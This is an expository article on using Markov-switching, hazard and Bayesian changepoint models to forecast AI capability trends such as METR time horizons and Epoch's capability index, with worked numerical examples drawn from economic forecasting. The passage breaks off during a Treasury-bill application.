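# Regime-switching and changepoint models as sources of forecasting inputs for AI

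## What a change in trend does to a forecast

Regime-switching and changepoint models are statistical models of a quantity whose behaviour changes from time to time, such as one that grows at a steady rate for several years and then at a different rate. A typical forecast of AI progress extends a past growth rate to a later date. These models add an explicit probability that the rate will change before that date.

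### How a trend becomes a forecast

Many forecasts of this type are Monte Carlo simulations. The forecaster specifies an input distribution for each uncertain quantity, meaning the range of values it might take and how probable each value is. A computer draws one value from every input distribution, calculates the outcome, and repeats this thousands of times. If AI reaches a given level of capability by 2029 in 3,000 of 10,000 runs, the forecast gives that event a probability of 30%. If the input distributions give an event no probability, it will not occur in any run.

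When a forecast extends a trend, the input that matters most is the growth rate. Forecasters commonly estimate it by fitting a straight line to past data on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps upward stand for equal multiplications:

$$\log_2 y_t = a + b\,t + e_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the quantity at time $t$, $a$ is the starting level, $b$ is the slope in doublings per year, and $e_t$ is the noise, or scatter, of individual points around the line. A slope of 3 means a doubling every four months.

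The time horizon is one quantity that forecasters treat in this way. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures it mostly on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, then fits a curve for each AI model relating task length to the chance of success (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put its doubling time at about seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) added that the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024.

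The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score per model. It set the scale arbitrarily by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. A slope in points per year therefore means nothing alone, but a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so a four-month doubling time would equal 15 points a year and a seven-month doubling time about 8.6. The ECI needs no logarithm because its scale is already linear. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records a move to a new statistical method for the index on 4 November 2026, so the ECI values below come from the older method.

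Analysts usually fit the trend in either measure to frontier points, the models that scored higher than every earlier model.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on a logarithmic scale. Even if the ability of AI models rose at a perfectly steady pace, the time horizon would rise quickly through the easy range and more slowly after it. A change in the trend can therefore come from how ability is measured, without any change in the pace of progress.

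### The cost of a break

A break, or changepoint, is a date when the level, growth rate or noise of a series changes and stays changed for some time. A regime is a period in which the series follows one fixed set of parameters. The size of a break in growth is the new growth rate divided by the old one.

METR has reported doubling times of 4 months and 7 months. Over 36 months, a quantity that doubles every 4 months doubles nine times and grows $2^9 = 512$-fold, while one that doubles every 7 months doubles 36/7 ≈ 5.1 times and grows about 35-fold. The doubling times differ by less than a factor of two, but the forecasts differ by a factor of more than 14 because the growth rate is in the exponent.

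A break may also come partway. If the rate is $b$ until time $\tau$ and $kb$ from then until the forecast date $H$, the number of doublings is

$$b\tau + kb\,(H-\tau)$$

A forecast that ignores the break is off by $b(k-1)(H-\tau)$ doublings, so an early break causes a larger error than a late one of the same size. The table applies the formula to a quantity that now doubles every 7 months and whose trend changes after one year.

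| From the end of year one | Break size | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| No break | 1 | 35-fold |
| Doubling time falls to 4 months | 1.75 | 210-fold |
| Doubling time rises to 14 months | 0.5 | 11-fold |
| Growth ends | 0 | 3.3-fold |

Suppose, for illustration, that a simulation gives the first row a 70% probability and each of the others 10%. The median outcome is still 35-fold, but the mean rises to about 47-fold, and one run in ten ends at six times the value the plain trend would give. These outcomes form a simple predictive distribution, which is the distribution of a future value after averaging over everything uncertain, including future breaks.

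### Why the error margin of a fitted slope is no help

A fitted line comes with an error margin, and it is tempting to treat that margin as cover for surprises of every kind. The textbook formula shows why it is not. For a line fitted by least squares to $n$ points, the variance of the forecast error at time $t$ is

$$\sigma^2\left[1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(t-\bar t)^2}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}\right]$$

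where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\bar t$ the average date in the data. The three terms in the bracket stand for the scatter of single points, the uncertainty about the level and the uncertainty about the slope. All of them rest on the assumption that one level and one slope hold for every date, past and future, and there is no term for the chance that the slope will change. Moreover, the last two terms shrink as data accumulate. A long, smooth record gives a narrow margin even if growth is about to end.

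More elaborate margins can share this assumption. Epoch AI has fitted separate lines to ECI frontier points for reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, and for non-reasoning models, the older kind. To obtain a 90% band, Epoch AI refits each line to 500 resampled versions of the index and adds the scatter around the line. Each of the 500 lines is straight from end to end. On 27 February 2025, the band for non-reasoning models ran from 130.3 to 140.4, while the line for reasoning models stood at 143.8. The band was correctly calculated for the next non-reasoning model, but anyone who had taken it as the plausible range for AI as a whole would have forecast too low.

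Better measurement does not close the gap either. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through METR's analysis, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% shift either way in a seven-month doubling time gives between 26-fold and 52-fold growth over three years, which is still far below 512-fold.

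*Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* (Li, 2026) studied prediction intervals whose margins come from past forecast errors. After Australia moved its electricity market to five-minute settlement, a 90% interval for prices, fixed beforehand, covered only 51.5% of the next 400 days. Not every break does this much damage. Across nine announced breaks in power markets and at a central bank, restarting one such method at the announced date brought a detectable gain only at the one large break. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate the size of a possible break as well as its probability.

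### Breaks in level, growth rate and noise

Economists have a standard notation for breaks, which Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, set out for regression models in general. For a straight-line trend with $m$ breaks, and hence $m+1$ regimes, it comes to

$$y_t = a_j + b_j t + u_t \quad \text{for } t = T_{j-1}+1,\dots,T_j$$

where $y_t$ is now the series on its straight-line scale, $j$ numbers the regimes, $u_t$ is the noise and $T_j$ is the last date of regime $j$.

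A break in level is a one-off jump that leaves the slope unchanged. If the jump doubles the quantity, a forecast that misses it will be too low by a factor of two at every later date. A break in growth rate changes $b_j$, so the error compounds. In the example above, the factor of 14 after three years becomes more than 200 after six. Both breaks can occur together, as in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), where a jump combined with a faster trend best described three of four capability measures.

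A break in noise changes the width of the range around the central forecast, but not the central forecast itself. It also makes other kinds of break harder to establish. Every test for breaks has a false positive rate, which is how often it reports a break in data that contain none. Casini and Perron warn that an unrecognised change in noise can push this rate far from the one the analyst chose.

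For a forecast of AI progress, the outcomes of most interest are acceleration (a break size above 1), slowing (between 0 and 1) and the end of growth (0). The end of growth is especially hard to foresee from the data. An S-shaped curve looks like an exponential on its left side, and METR notes that with data from that side only, small differences can produce wildly different ceilings. The test may also run out of hard tasks before growth ends, so a flat stretch in the series could reflect the limits of the test or a real stop in progress. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

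### Past breaks and future breaks

Whether a break happened in the past is a separate question from how likely a break is before the forecast date, and people often use evidence about one question to answer the other.

The methods that Casini and Perron review find breaks in past data. An analyst takes a finished sample, tries the possible ways of dividing it into regimes, and keeps the division with the smallest sum of squared errors. The last regime ends by convention at the last observation, and the calculation doesn't cover what happens afterward. Most econometric tests for breaks also exclude a stretch at either end of the sample, so a very recent break, the kind a forecaster most wants to know about, is among the hardest to confirm.

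Past breaks matter for a forecast because they determine which data still describe the present. *SynForecast* (2026) demonstrates this with artificial monthly series that each have a single jump in level at a chosen point. A method that repeats the last season was unaffected unless the jump fell within that season. A neural network that used only the latest 18 observations became much less accurate when the jump fell inside that window, but older jumps hardly affected it. A smoothing method fitted to the whole history lost a little accuracy from any jump six or more observations back. A forecaster can therefore limit the harm from a past break by choosing how much history to use, but no such choice removes the harm from a break that falls between the last data point and the forecast date.

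Forecasts of future breaks depend mainly on the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a regime ends, given that it has lasted until now. If the hazard is a constant 20% a year, the probability that a regime lasts three years is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the chance of at least one break in that time is about 49%. The hazard can also rise or fall with the run length, which is the time since the last break.

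Forecasters can't observe a hazard rate directly, so they assign probabilities to its possible values. These probabilities are called the prior before the forecaster takes the data into account and the posterior afterwards. Suppose a forecaster thinks hazards of 10% and 30% a year are equally likely, and three years then pass without a break. The probability of that is 0.73 under the lower hazard and 0.34 under the higher, so the posterior probability of the lower hazard is 0.73/(0.73 + 0.34), or 68%. The chance of a break in the following year falls only from 20% to about 16%.

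Even if an analyst proves that a series sped up in 2024, as Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports for the ECI, the new rate may not last. Matheus Popst, in a comment on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, argues that the recent acceleration may be temporary because laboratories are expanding methods that are expensive to scale and that started from a very low base. If he is right, the finding that raises the estimate of today's growth rate also raises the chance of a slowdown.

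METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a range for the past change in trend but only a weakly held judgment about the next one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR access to internal data. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it had no confidence in that conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

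### Three families of model

Three families of models account for future breaks. Markov-switching models let a series move among a small number of regimes and give each move a transition probability, which is the chance that it happens in one time step. In Bayesian changepoint models, each new regime can have parameters unlike any seen before, and the models combine a prior on how often breaks occur with a prior on what follows them. Hazard-of-break models use the number and spacing of past breaks to estimate how soon the next one will come.

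## Markov-switching models of growth

Goldfeld and Quandt introduced Markov-switching models in 1973, according to *MSTest* (2024), which presents software for testing them. Economists adopted the models widely after Hamilton applied one to US output in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (1989). He found that the postwar economy repeatedly shifted from positive to negative growth, and that a typical recession permanently lowered the level of output by 3%, although growth then returned to its earlier rate.

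### Two growth rates and a transition matrix

An analyst who sees a break in past data can fit one average before the break and another after it. Hamilton (2005), in *Regime-Switching Models*, objects that this cannot be the whole account, because nobody at the start of the series could have predicted the date of the change with certainty. A complete model also needs a probability law for the change itself. The simplest version, which Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, uses as his introduction, has two regimes:

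$$g_t = m_{s_t} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here $g_t$ is growth in period $t$, $s_t$ is the regime in that period (1 or 2), $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the average growth rates of the two regimes, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The analyst observes growth but not the regime. The 1989 model also let growth depend on its deviation from the regime average in each of the previous four quarters.

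The transition probabilities fit in a small table, the transition matrix:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix} p_{11} & 1-p_{11}\\ 1-p_{22} & p_{22}\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of the transition matrix corresponds to the present regime and each column to the next one, so $p_{11}$ is the probability of staying in regime 1 for another period. The model is called "Markov" because it assumes that these probabilities depend only on the present regime, not on how the series got there or how long it has stayed.

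The expected length of a regime follows directly. Call it $D$ and the chance of staying $p$. The regime lasts one period for certain, and with probability $p$ it then faces the same prospects as at the start, so $D = 1 + pD$ and

$$D = \frac{1}{1-p}$$

The hazard rate is constant at $1-p$. Hamilton's 2016 survey gives two sets of values for US output between 1947 and 2004, one calculated from the growth figures alone and the other using the recession dates set by a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). The expected durations in the last two rows follow from the formula.

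| | Growth figures alone | NBER dates |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth in expansion (% a year) | 4.62 | 4.5 |
| Average growth in recession (% a year) | −0.48 | −1.2 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 3.34 | 3.5 |
| Chance that an expansion continues, per quarter | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Chance that a recession continues, per quarter | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Expected length of an expansion (quarters) | 12.5 | 20 |
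| Expected length of a recession (quarters) | 3.8 | 4.5 |

The two sets of estimates differ by only 0.03 in the probability of staying in an expansion, but that raises the expected length of an expansion from about three years to five. For most other purposes the estimates are very similar, as Hamilton says. When the probability $p$ of staying in a regime is close to 1, a small error in $p$ causes a large error in how long the forecaster expects the present regime to last.

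### Inferring the present regime

Nobody observes the regime directly, so the analyst uses Hamilton's filter to estimate the probability of each regime and update it whenever a new figure arrives. Suppose the growth figures so far give a 90% chance that the US economy is in expansion, and growth in the next quarter is −2% at an annual rate.

The analyst begins by predicting the regime before looking at the new figure:

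$$\Pr(s_t=j \mid \text{data to } t-1) = \sum_i p_{ij}\,\Pr(s_{t-1}=i \mid \text{data to } t-1)$$

The estimates from growth alone give a predicted chance of expansion of 0.92 × 0.90 + 0.26 × 0.10, or about 0.85, and a chance of recession of about 0.15.

The next step is to weight each prediction by the likelihood of the new figure under that regime, using the bell curve with average $m_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Growth of −2% is 6.6 points below the expansion average but only 1.5 points below the recession average, so it is about 6.4 times as likely in a recession as in an expansion.

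The two products do not add up to 1, so the analyst finally normalises them by dividing each by their sum:

$$\Pr(s_t=j \mid \text{data to } t) = \frac{\Pr(s_t=j \mid \text{data to } t-1)\; f(g_t \mid s_t=j)}{\sum_i \Pr(s_t=i \mid \text{data to } t-1)\; f(g_t \mid s_t=i)}$$

The probability of recession is 52%. A second consecutive quarter at −2% would raise it to 83%. So when the noise is two-thirds as large as the gap between the regimes, one bad quarter is poor evidence of a regime change, but two in a row are fairly good evidence.

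The filter also produces the likelihood used to estimate the model. The denominator is the probability density the model assigned to the new figure before it arrived. The sum of the logarithms of these densities over the whole sample is the log likelihood, and the analyst searches for the averages, noise and transition probabilities that maximize it. The likelihood can have several peaks, so Hamilton advises starting the search from many points.

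The analyst has to choose the number of regimes or test for it, as *MSTest* emphasises, since fitting the model does not determine it. The usual test does not work because, if growth has only one regime, the probability of staying in regime 1 has no true value to estimate, and the test statistic no longer follows its standard distribution. Econometricians have built special tests instead. In one by Carrasco, Hu and Ploberger, which Hamilton recommends, the analyst simulates many series without switching and checks whether the test statistic from the real series exceeds those from the simulated series.

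### From transition probabilities to a forecast

Suppose an index of AI capability grows by 8 points a year in a slow regime and 15 in a fast one, close to the rates Epoch AI reports for the ECI before and after its acceleration. For illustration, assume that the index has just completed a fast year and that its yearly chance of staying in its current regime is 0.9 in the slow regime and 0.8 in the fast one. A slow regime then lasts ten years on average and a fast one five.

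The chance that next year is fast is 0.80. The index can be in the fast regime in year two by staying there (0.80 × 0.8) or by returning from the slow regime (0.20 × 0.1), for a total chance of 0.66. The same calculation gives 0.56 for year three. Expected growth each year is 8 points plus 7 times the chance of a fast year, which gives 13.6, 12.6 and 11.9 points, or about 38 in total. A forecast that extended the fast rate for all three years would give 45.

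A simulation draws whole paths instead of averages. Leaving aside the noise within each regime, there are four possible totals:

| Fast years out of three | Growth over three years | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 points | 51% |
| 2 | 38 points | 16% |
| 1 | 31 points | 17% |
| 0 | 24 points | 16% |

The median run therefore still ends at 45 points. Switching affects the lower half of the distribution, so a forecaster who published only the median would hide its effect.

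For any number of years $k$ ahead, the chance of being in the fast regime is

$$q_k = \pi + \rho^k (q_0 - \pi), \qquad \pi = \frac{1-p_{\text{slow}}}{(1-p_{\text{slow}})+(1-p_{\text{fast}})}, \qquad \rho = p_{\text{slow}}+p_{\text{fast}}-1$$

where $q_0$ is the present probability of the fast regime, $p_{\text{slow}}$ and $p_{\text{fast}}$ are the chances of staying, and $\pi$ is the long-run share of fast years. With these numbers $\pi$ = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), or one third, and $\rho$ is 0.7. The long-run growth rate is therefore 10.3 points a year, whichever regime the index is in today. After five years only 17% of the initial advantage remains. Over ten years the model gives about 114 points, compared with 150 for the plain trend.

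The forecast accounts for uncertainty about the current regime through $q_0$. If the filtered probability of the fast regime is only 70% today, expected growth over three years falls from 38 points to 35. If the index is in the slow regime, expected growth falls to 27 points.

### Transition probabilities that change

A constant hazard is a strong assumption. One way to relax it is to let the transition probabilities depend on other variables. Filardo, in *Choosing Information Variables for Transition Probabilities* (1998), lists the strength of the economy and other leading indicators among the candidates, and mentions studies of business cycles, interest rates, asset prices and exchange rates that took this approach. The usual form is a logistic curve, which keeps the result between 0 and 1:

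$$p_{\text{fast}}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+cx)}}$$

In an AI forecast, $x$ might be the growth of spending on computing power, measured relative to its average. If $a$ is 1.39, the chance of staying in the fast regime is 0.8 when spending grows at its average rate. If $c$ is 1 and $x$ falls to −1, the chance drops to about 0.6. The filter works as before, with a different transition matrix each year. To forecast several years ahead, however, the forecaster must also forecast $x$, so uncertainty about future spending adds to the uncertainty about the regime.

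Estimating $c$ is difficult because only periods near a change of regime provide much information about what causes changes, and most series contain few such periods. Hamilton gives this as the reason most applications keep the transition probabilities constant.

The hazard of leaving a regime can also depend on how long the regime has lasted. Kim and Nelson, in *Business Cycle Turning Points, A New Coincident Index, and Tests of Duration* (1998), built tests for this dependence into a regime-switching model of the business cycle. The analyst can split a regime by age, treating "fast, first year" and "fast, second year" as separate states, and still use the ordinary filter.

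Whether the hazard rises as a regime ages can greatly affect forecasts of how long the regime will last, even if early data hardly reveal the rise. Suppose a fast regime has a 10% chance of ending in its first year, and this chance rises by 10 percentage points each year. The regime survives three years with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 50%. With a constant hazard of 20%, the probability is 51%. An analyst who had seen many fast regimes, but none beyond their third year, could barely distinguish a rising hazard from a constant one by counting how many regimes lasted three years. For a regime that has already lasted three years, the chance of three more is 51% under the constant hazard and 12% under the rising one.

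In AI, the hazard of a growth regime ending could rise or fall as the regime ages. It would rise if a training method yields less and less as laboratories use it up, and fall if a new method is most likely to disappoint in its early years.

### The forecasting record

Markov-switching models are good at recognising recessions. Since 2005 Hamilton has published a recession probability each quarter, using only the output figures available at the time and waiting one further quarter before judging each quarter. He has never revised the published values, and his 2016 survey reports that they have tracked the NBER's recession dates closely. The models have a much weaker record at forecasting growth than at recognising which regime the economy was in a few months earlier.

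Clements and Krolzig (1998), in *A comparison of the forecast performance of Markov-switching and threshold autoregressive models*, used real data and simulations to compare forecasts of postwar US output from a Markov-switching model and a threshold model, in which the regime depends on past values of the series. Neither type of model consistently forecast better than a simple linear one.

In *Predicting Markov-Switching Vector Autoregressive Processes*, Krolzig (2000) fitted Hamilton's original model to data from 1952 to 1984 and then forecast growth from 1985 to mid-1996, moving forward one quarter at a time. This gave 46 forecasts one quarter ahead and 39 eight quarters ahead. Overall, a linear model did slightly better than Hamilton's.

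Krolzig then tested how much the switching model could gain under ideal conditions by generating 1,000 artificial series from Hamilton's model, which guaranteed that the regimes existed. The standard deviation of the one-quarter forecast error was 1.03 for the linear model and 1.01, about 2% lower, for a switching model estimated from each series. Knowing the true parameters reduced it only to 0.98. At twelve quarters, the longest horizon, it was 1.07 for both the linear and the estimated switching model.

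The formula for $q_k$ shows why it is so small. With the US estimates in the table above, $\rho$ is 0.92 + 0.74 − 1 = 0.66 per quarter. If the current state is known with certainty, the forecasts for expansion and recession differ by 3.4 percentage points for the next quarter but by only 1.0 point a year ahead, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3.3 points. A linear model captures part of this difference too, because low growth last quarter also lowers its forecast.

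Dacco and Satchell made a stronger claim about exchange rates in *Why do regime-switching models forecast so badly?* (1999). They showed that even forecasts from the true switching model can have a larger average squared error than a random walk, which forecasts no change. The AI index shows how a correct model can similarly do worse than a simple benchmark if the forecaster treats the likelier regime as certain. Two years ahead, the chance of the fast regime is 0.66. Counting only the error from uncertainty about the regime, a forecaster who assumes the fast regime and predicts 15 points has an average squared error of 16.7. Ignoring regimes and predicting the long-run average of 10.3 gives 16.2, while weighting both regimes by their probabilities and predicting 12.6 gives 11.0.

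In later simulations covering a wide range of specifications, Bessec and Bouabdallah (*What Causes The Forecasting Failure of Markov-Switching Models?*) again found a better fit to past data but little gain in prediction. They divided the forecast error into four components and traced most of it to mispredicting the future regime.

In reply to this record, Krolzig argued that a switching model should have its largest advantage in the rarer regime, where a linear forecast is furthest from the truth. He added a third regime of high growth, let the noise differ between regimes, and forecast output from several starting dates around the 1990/91 recession. He called the improvement over the linear model striking, and a version that modelled employment alongside output also did consistently better than its linear counterpart. But this recession is a single episode, and he picked it because the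 theory predicted that a switching model would do well there.

Boot and Pick, in a working paper for the Dutch central bank, accept that switching models have often done worse than simple benchmarks, citing studies of exchange rates and US output. Pick's summary, *Forecasting with Markov switching models* (2015), attributes much of this to the choice of test period. Most tests fell in the Great Moderation, the unusually calm decades after the mid-1980s, and in a symmetric model with three regimes, a linear forecast is the best available while the economy is in the middle regime. The summary also reports that forecasts improve dramatically when the forecaster accounts for uncertainty about the regime in weighting past observations.

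However, the switching model does not always do better in turbulent periods. *Estimating high-dimensional Markov-switching VARs* (2021) tested a two-regime model on monthly stock returns. From 2010 to 2018, its mean squared error was 0.527, against 0.640 for a forecast that repeated the historical average. When the test period was extended back to 2007 to include the financial crisis, the errors were 0.913 and 0.928, so the advantage nearly disappeared. If the forecasts for 2010 to 2018 were the same in both tests, the switching model's mean squared error must have been about 16% higher than the historical average's from 2007 to 2009.

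Nearly all of these comparisons concern point forecasts. Simulating AI progress requires the whole distribution, and the case for switching models is stronger for that purpose. Their predictive distribution is a mixture of normal distributions, which can be skewed or have two peaks. Krolzig concluded that a linear model with normal errors is a poor choice for forecast intervals, even when its central forecast is almost the same as a switching model's.

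### How many changes the models learned from

Business cycles are the favourable case for Markov-switching models, but even they provide few regime changes to learn from. When Hamilton wrote his survey, the United States had had 11 postwar recessions, or roughly 22 regime changes. Only recession quarters carry information about growth during recessions, so all the parameters for that regime have to be estimated from about 50 observations. Hamilton judged this enough to estimate one or two parameters fairly well, and recommended letting only a few of them switch, such as the average and the noise. Krolzig's model of output and employment had fewer recessions to learn from. Its recession regime matches four episodes between 1962 and 1997, and only three of them came before the recession he used as a test.

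With 11 endings in 50 recession quarters, the estimated chance that a recession ends in any given quarter is 22%. The standard error is about 6 percentage points, so the 95% range is roughly 10% to 34%. At 10%, the expected length of a recession is ten quarters, and at 34% it is about three.

An AI series with a single acceleration contains one move from slow to fast growth and none from fast to slow. Every fast year before the last observation was followed by another fast year, so the value of $p_{\text{fast}}$ that best fits the data is exactly 1. Taken literally, the estimated model forecasts that fast growth will never end. Any other value of $p_{\text{fast}}$ has to come from outside the series.

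### Whether regimes recur

The other main limitation is the assumption that regimes recur, which more data would not remove. A two-regime model can only return to growth rates it already contains. In the index example, every path grows by between 24 and 45 points over three years, apart from noise, whatever transition probabilities the forecaster chooses. The model has no regime for growth of 20 points a year, or for no growth.

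Hamilton argues that recurring regimes are the natural starting point in economics, because recessions and financial crises end, and a government that has changed its monetary policy once may change it back. He treats a permanent shift as the special case in which the probability of staying in the new regime is 1.

US output growth became permanently steadier in 1984, the last year of the sample that Krolzig used to fit Hamilton's model. Krolzig found that an adequate model of later data needed a third regime. In his model of output and employment, the high-growth regime that used to follow recessions did not appear after 1985. The original model's transition matrix allowed for another recession but not for a change in what expansions were like, and Krolzig suspected that a break of this kind was why the model had forecast so poorly.

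For AI, recurrence is most plausible where growth depends on spending. Funding and interest in the field slumped in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, in periods known as AI winters, and funding recovered both times. Some economic models produce similar swings in investment. In one by Acemoglu and Scott, which Hamilton describes, a discovery briefly makes further investment more profitable, and an unlucky sequence of events can then set off a large fall in investment and output. If laboratories sped up progress mainly by spending more, growth could fall back towards its earlier rate when spending does. Popst's argument that the recent acceleration draws on methods that are expensive to scale would imply much the same.

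There have been only two AI winters, and both were declines in funding. METR's time-horizon trend begins in 2019, so nobody knows how either winter would have appeared on today's measures of capability.

Recurrence is much less plausible when the cause of a change is knowledge. Laboratories that have learned to train reasoning models will not forget how. Growth could slow once they exhaust the gains from that method, but there is no particular reason for it to slow to 8 points a year instead of 5 or 11. If AI systems took over most AI research, the resulting growth rate might have no precedent in the data. A lasting legal limit on training, or a physical limit on computing power, could also cause an unprecedented stop.

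A forecaster who takes such outcomes seriously has to add them to the model. Song and Woźniak (2021), in *Markov Switching*, cover variants such as changepoint models, in which the series never returns to an old regime, and infinite hidden Markov models, which set no limit on the number of regimes. A forecaster can also keep to a few regimes and choose them partly by judgment. *Regime-Switching Density Forecasts Using Economists' Scenarios* (2021) does this for US output. It estimates a switching model under 13 different priors and uses economists' scenarios, such as those the Federal Reserve writes for its annual bank stress tests.

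In the AI example the forecaster could add a third regime, in which growth is zero and from which there is no return, and give it a 5% chance each year from either of the others. With the regimes in the order slow, fast and stopped, the transition matrix becomes

$$P=\begin{pmatrix} 0.855 & 0.095 & 0.05\\ 0.19 & 0.76 & 0.05\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

If growth has a 5% chance of stopping each year, the chance that it has stopped is 14% by the third year and 40% by the tenth. Expected growth falls from 38 points to about 35 over three years, and from 114 to 88 over ten. The 5% is pure judgment, since the index has never stopped growing. It still lowers the ten-year forecast by 26 points, compared with the 36 points taken off the plain trend by switching between the slow and fast regimes.

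## Bayesian changepoint models that allow for new breaks

Bayesian changepoint models are not confined to the growth rates of past regimes, because every break starts a regime with parameters of its own.

### A series that only moves forward

Siddhartha Chib's *Estimation and comparison of multiple change-point models* (1998) made such models practical to estimate. Chib numbers the regimes in order of time. In each period the series either stays in its present regime or moves to the next one, and it cannot skip a regime or go back. With two breaks, and hence three regimes, the transition matrix is

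$$P=\begin{pmatrix} p_{11} & 1-p_{11} & 0\\ 0 & p_{22} & 1-p_{22}\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Earlier methods typically searched over every possible set of break dates. Six breaks can divide 606 monthly observations in about 66 trillion ways, so a full search is impractical. Chib's method uses simulation instead. The computer starts from a guess at the parameters and draws a plausible regime for every date. It then draws new parameters for each regime using the observations now assigned to it, and repeats both steps thousands of times. The share of repetitions in which a break falls in a given month is the posterior probability of a break in that month.

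The 1 in the bottom row means that the series stays in the third regime once it gets there. For past data, this only expresses the assumption that the sample contains two breaks. In a forecast, it gives a fourth regime zero probability. The analyst sets the 1 by fixing the number of breaks, so the data don't affect it. A model fitted with six breaks would likewise rule out a seventh, even if the data dated the first six well.

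Koop and Potter (2004) point out in *Forecasting and Estimating Multiple Change-Point Models* that fixing the number of breaks can also distort their dates. Suppose an analyst has 20 observations, assumes exactly one break, and sets the chance of staying in the first regime at 0.95. The prior probability of a break at the first opportunity is 5%. If no break has occurred before the last opportunity, the model must place one there, so the prior probability of a break just before the final observation is $0.95^{18}$, or about 40%. Anyone using such a model to test whether AI progress has recently changed pace would start with a strong bias towards finding that it has.

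### Averaging over breaks that have not happened yet

Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann extended Chib's model beyond the end of the sample in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (working paper 2004, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2006). They replaced the final 1 in the model's transition matrix with a probability below 1 and added further regimes after the last one in the sample. To get parameters for these future regimes, they assumed that the parameters of all regimes, past and future, come from the same higher-level distribution.

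In their application, each regime $j$ follows the equation

$$y_t = \beta_{j,0} + \beta_{j,1}\,y_{t-1} + \sigma_j\,\varepsilon_t$$

where $y_t$ is the series, $\beta_{j,0}$ a constant, $\beta_{j,1}$ the degree to which one month's value carries over into the next, and $\sigma_j$ the size of the noise. The higher-level distributions are

$$\beta_j \sim N(b_0, B_0), \qquad 1/\sigma_j^2 \sim \text{Gamma}(v_0, d_0), \qquad p_{jj} \sim \text{Beta}(a,b)$$

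The average $b_0$ describes a typical regime, and the spread $B_0$ measures how much regimes differ. If past regimes resembled each other, $B_0$ is small and the forecaster knows a good deal about the next one, but a large $B_0$ means the next regime could be almost anything. The beta distribution covers values between 0 and 1, so it suits the monthly chance $p_{jj}$ that a regime continues. Its parameters $a$ and $b$ reflect how long past regimes lasted. Pesaran and colleagues give $b_0$, $B_0$, $v_0$, $d_0$, $a$ and $b$ vague priors and update them using the past regimes.

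The forecast for $h$ months ahead is an average over every possible number and timing of new breaks. Let $p$ be the chance that the present regime continues for another month and $q$ the same chance for the regime after it. Then

$$f(y_{T+h}) = p^h f_0(y_{T+h}) + \sum_{j=1}^{h} p^{\,j-1}(1-p)\,q^{\,h-j}\, f_1(y_{T+h}\mid j) + \dots$$

Here $T$ is the last month of data, $f_0$ is the forecast distribution if no break comes, and $f_1(\cdot\mid j)$ is the distribution if a single break comes $j$ months ahead. The dots stand for the terms with two or more breaks. For $f_0$, the computer draws parameters from the posterior of the last observed regime. For $f_1$, it first draws $b_0$, $B_0$, $v_0$ and $d_0$ from their posterior, uses them to draw the parameters of a new regime, and then draws the series. Each further break adds another new regime. As the horizon lengthens, $p^h$ shrinks, so the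 forecast depends less on the present regime and more on the higher-level distribution.

The same idea works for the AI index in the earlier examples. Suppose, for illustration, that the index now grows by 15 points a year, that a break comes at the start of each year with probability 15%, and that the growth rate after any break comes from a normal distribution with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. Over three years, the chance of no break is 61% and expected growth is about 41 points, compared with 45 for the plain trend. A new regime has an 11% chance of growing faster than 15 points a year, which was impossible in the two-regime model. It also has an 11% chance of growing by less than 5 points a year, but a 0.6% chance of not growing at all. The forecaster still has to add a complete stop separately, as in the three-regime matrix above, because a normal distribution fitted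 to ordinary regimes gives it almost no probability.

### The Treasury-bill test

Pesaran and colleagues applied the method to the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. They used 606 monthly observations, from July 1947 to December 1997, and compared models with different numbers of breaks. The model with six breaks had a posterior probability of 82%, and the model with seven had 18%. In the six-break model, the breaks fell in November 1957, July 1960, September 1966, October 1979, October 1982 and July 1989.

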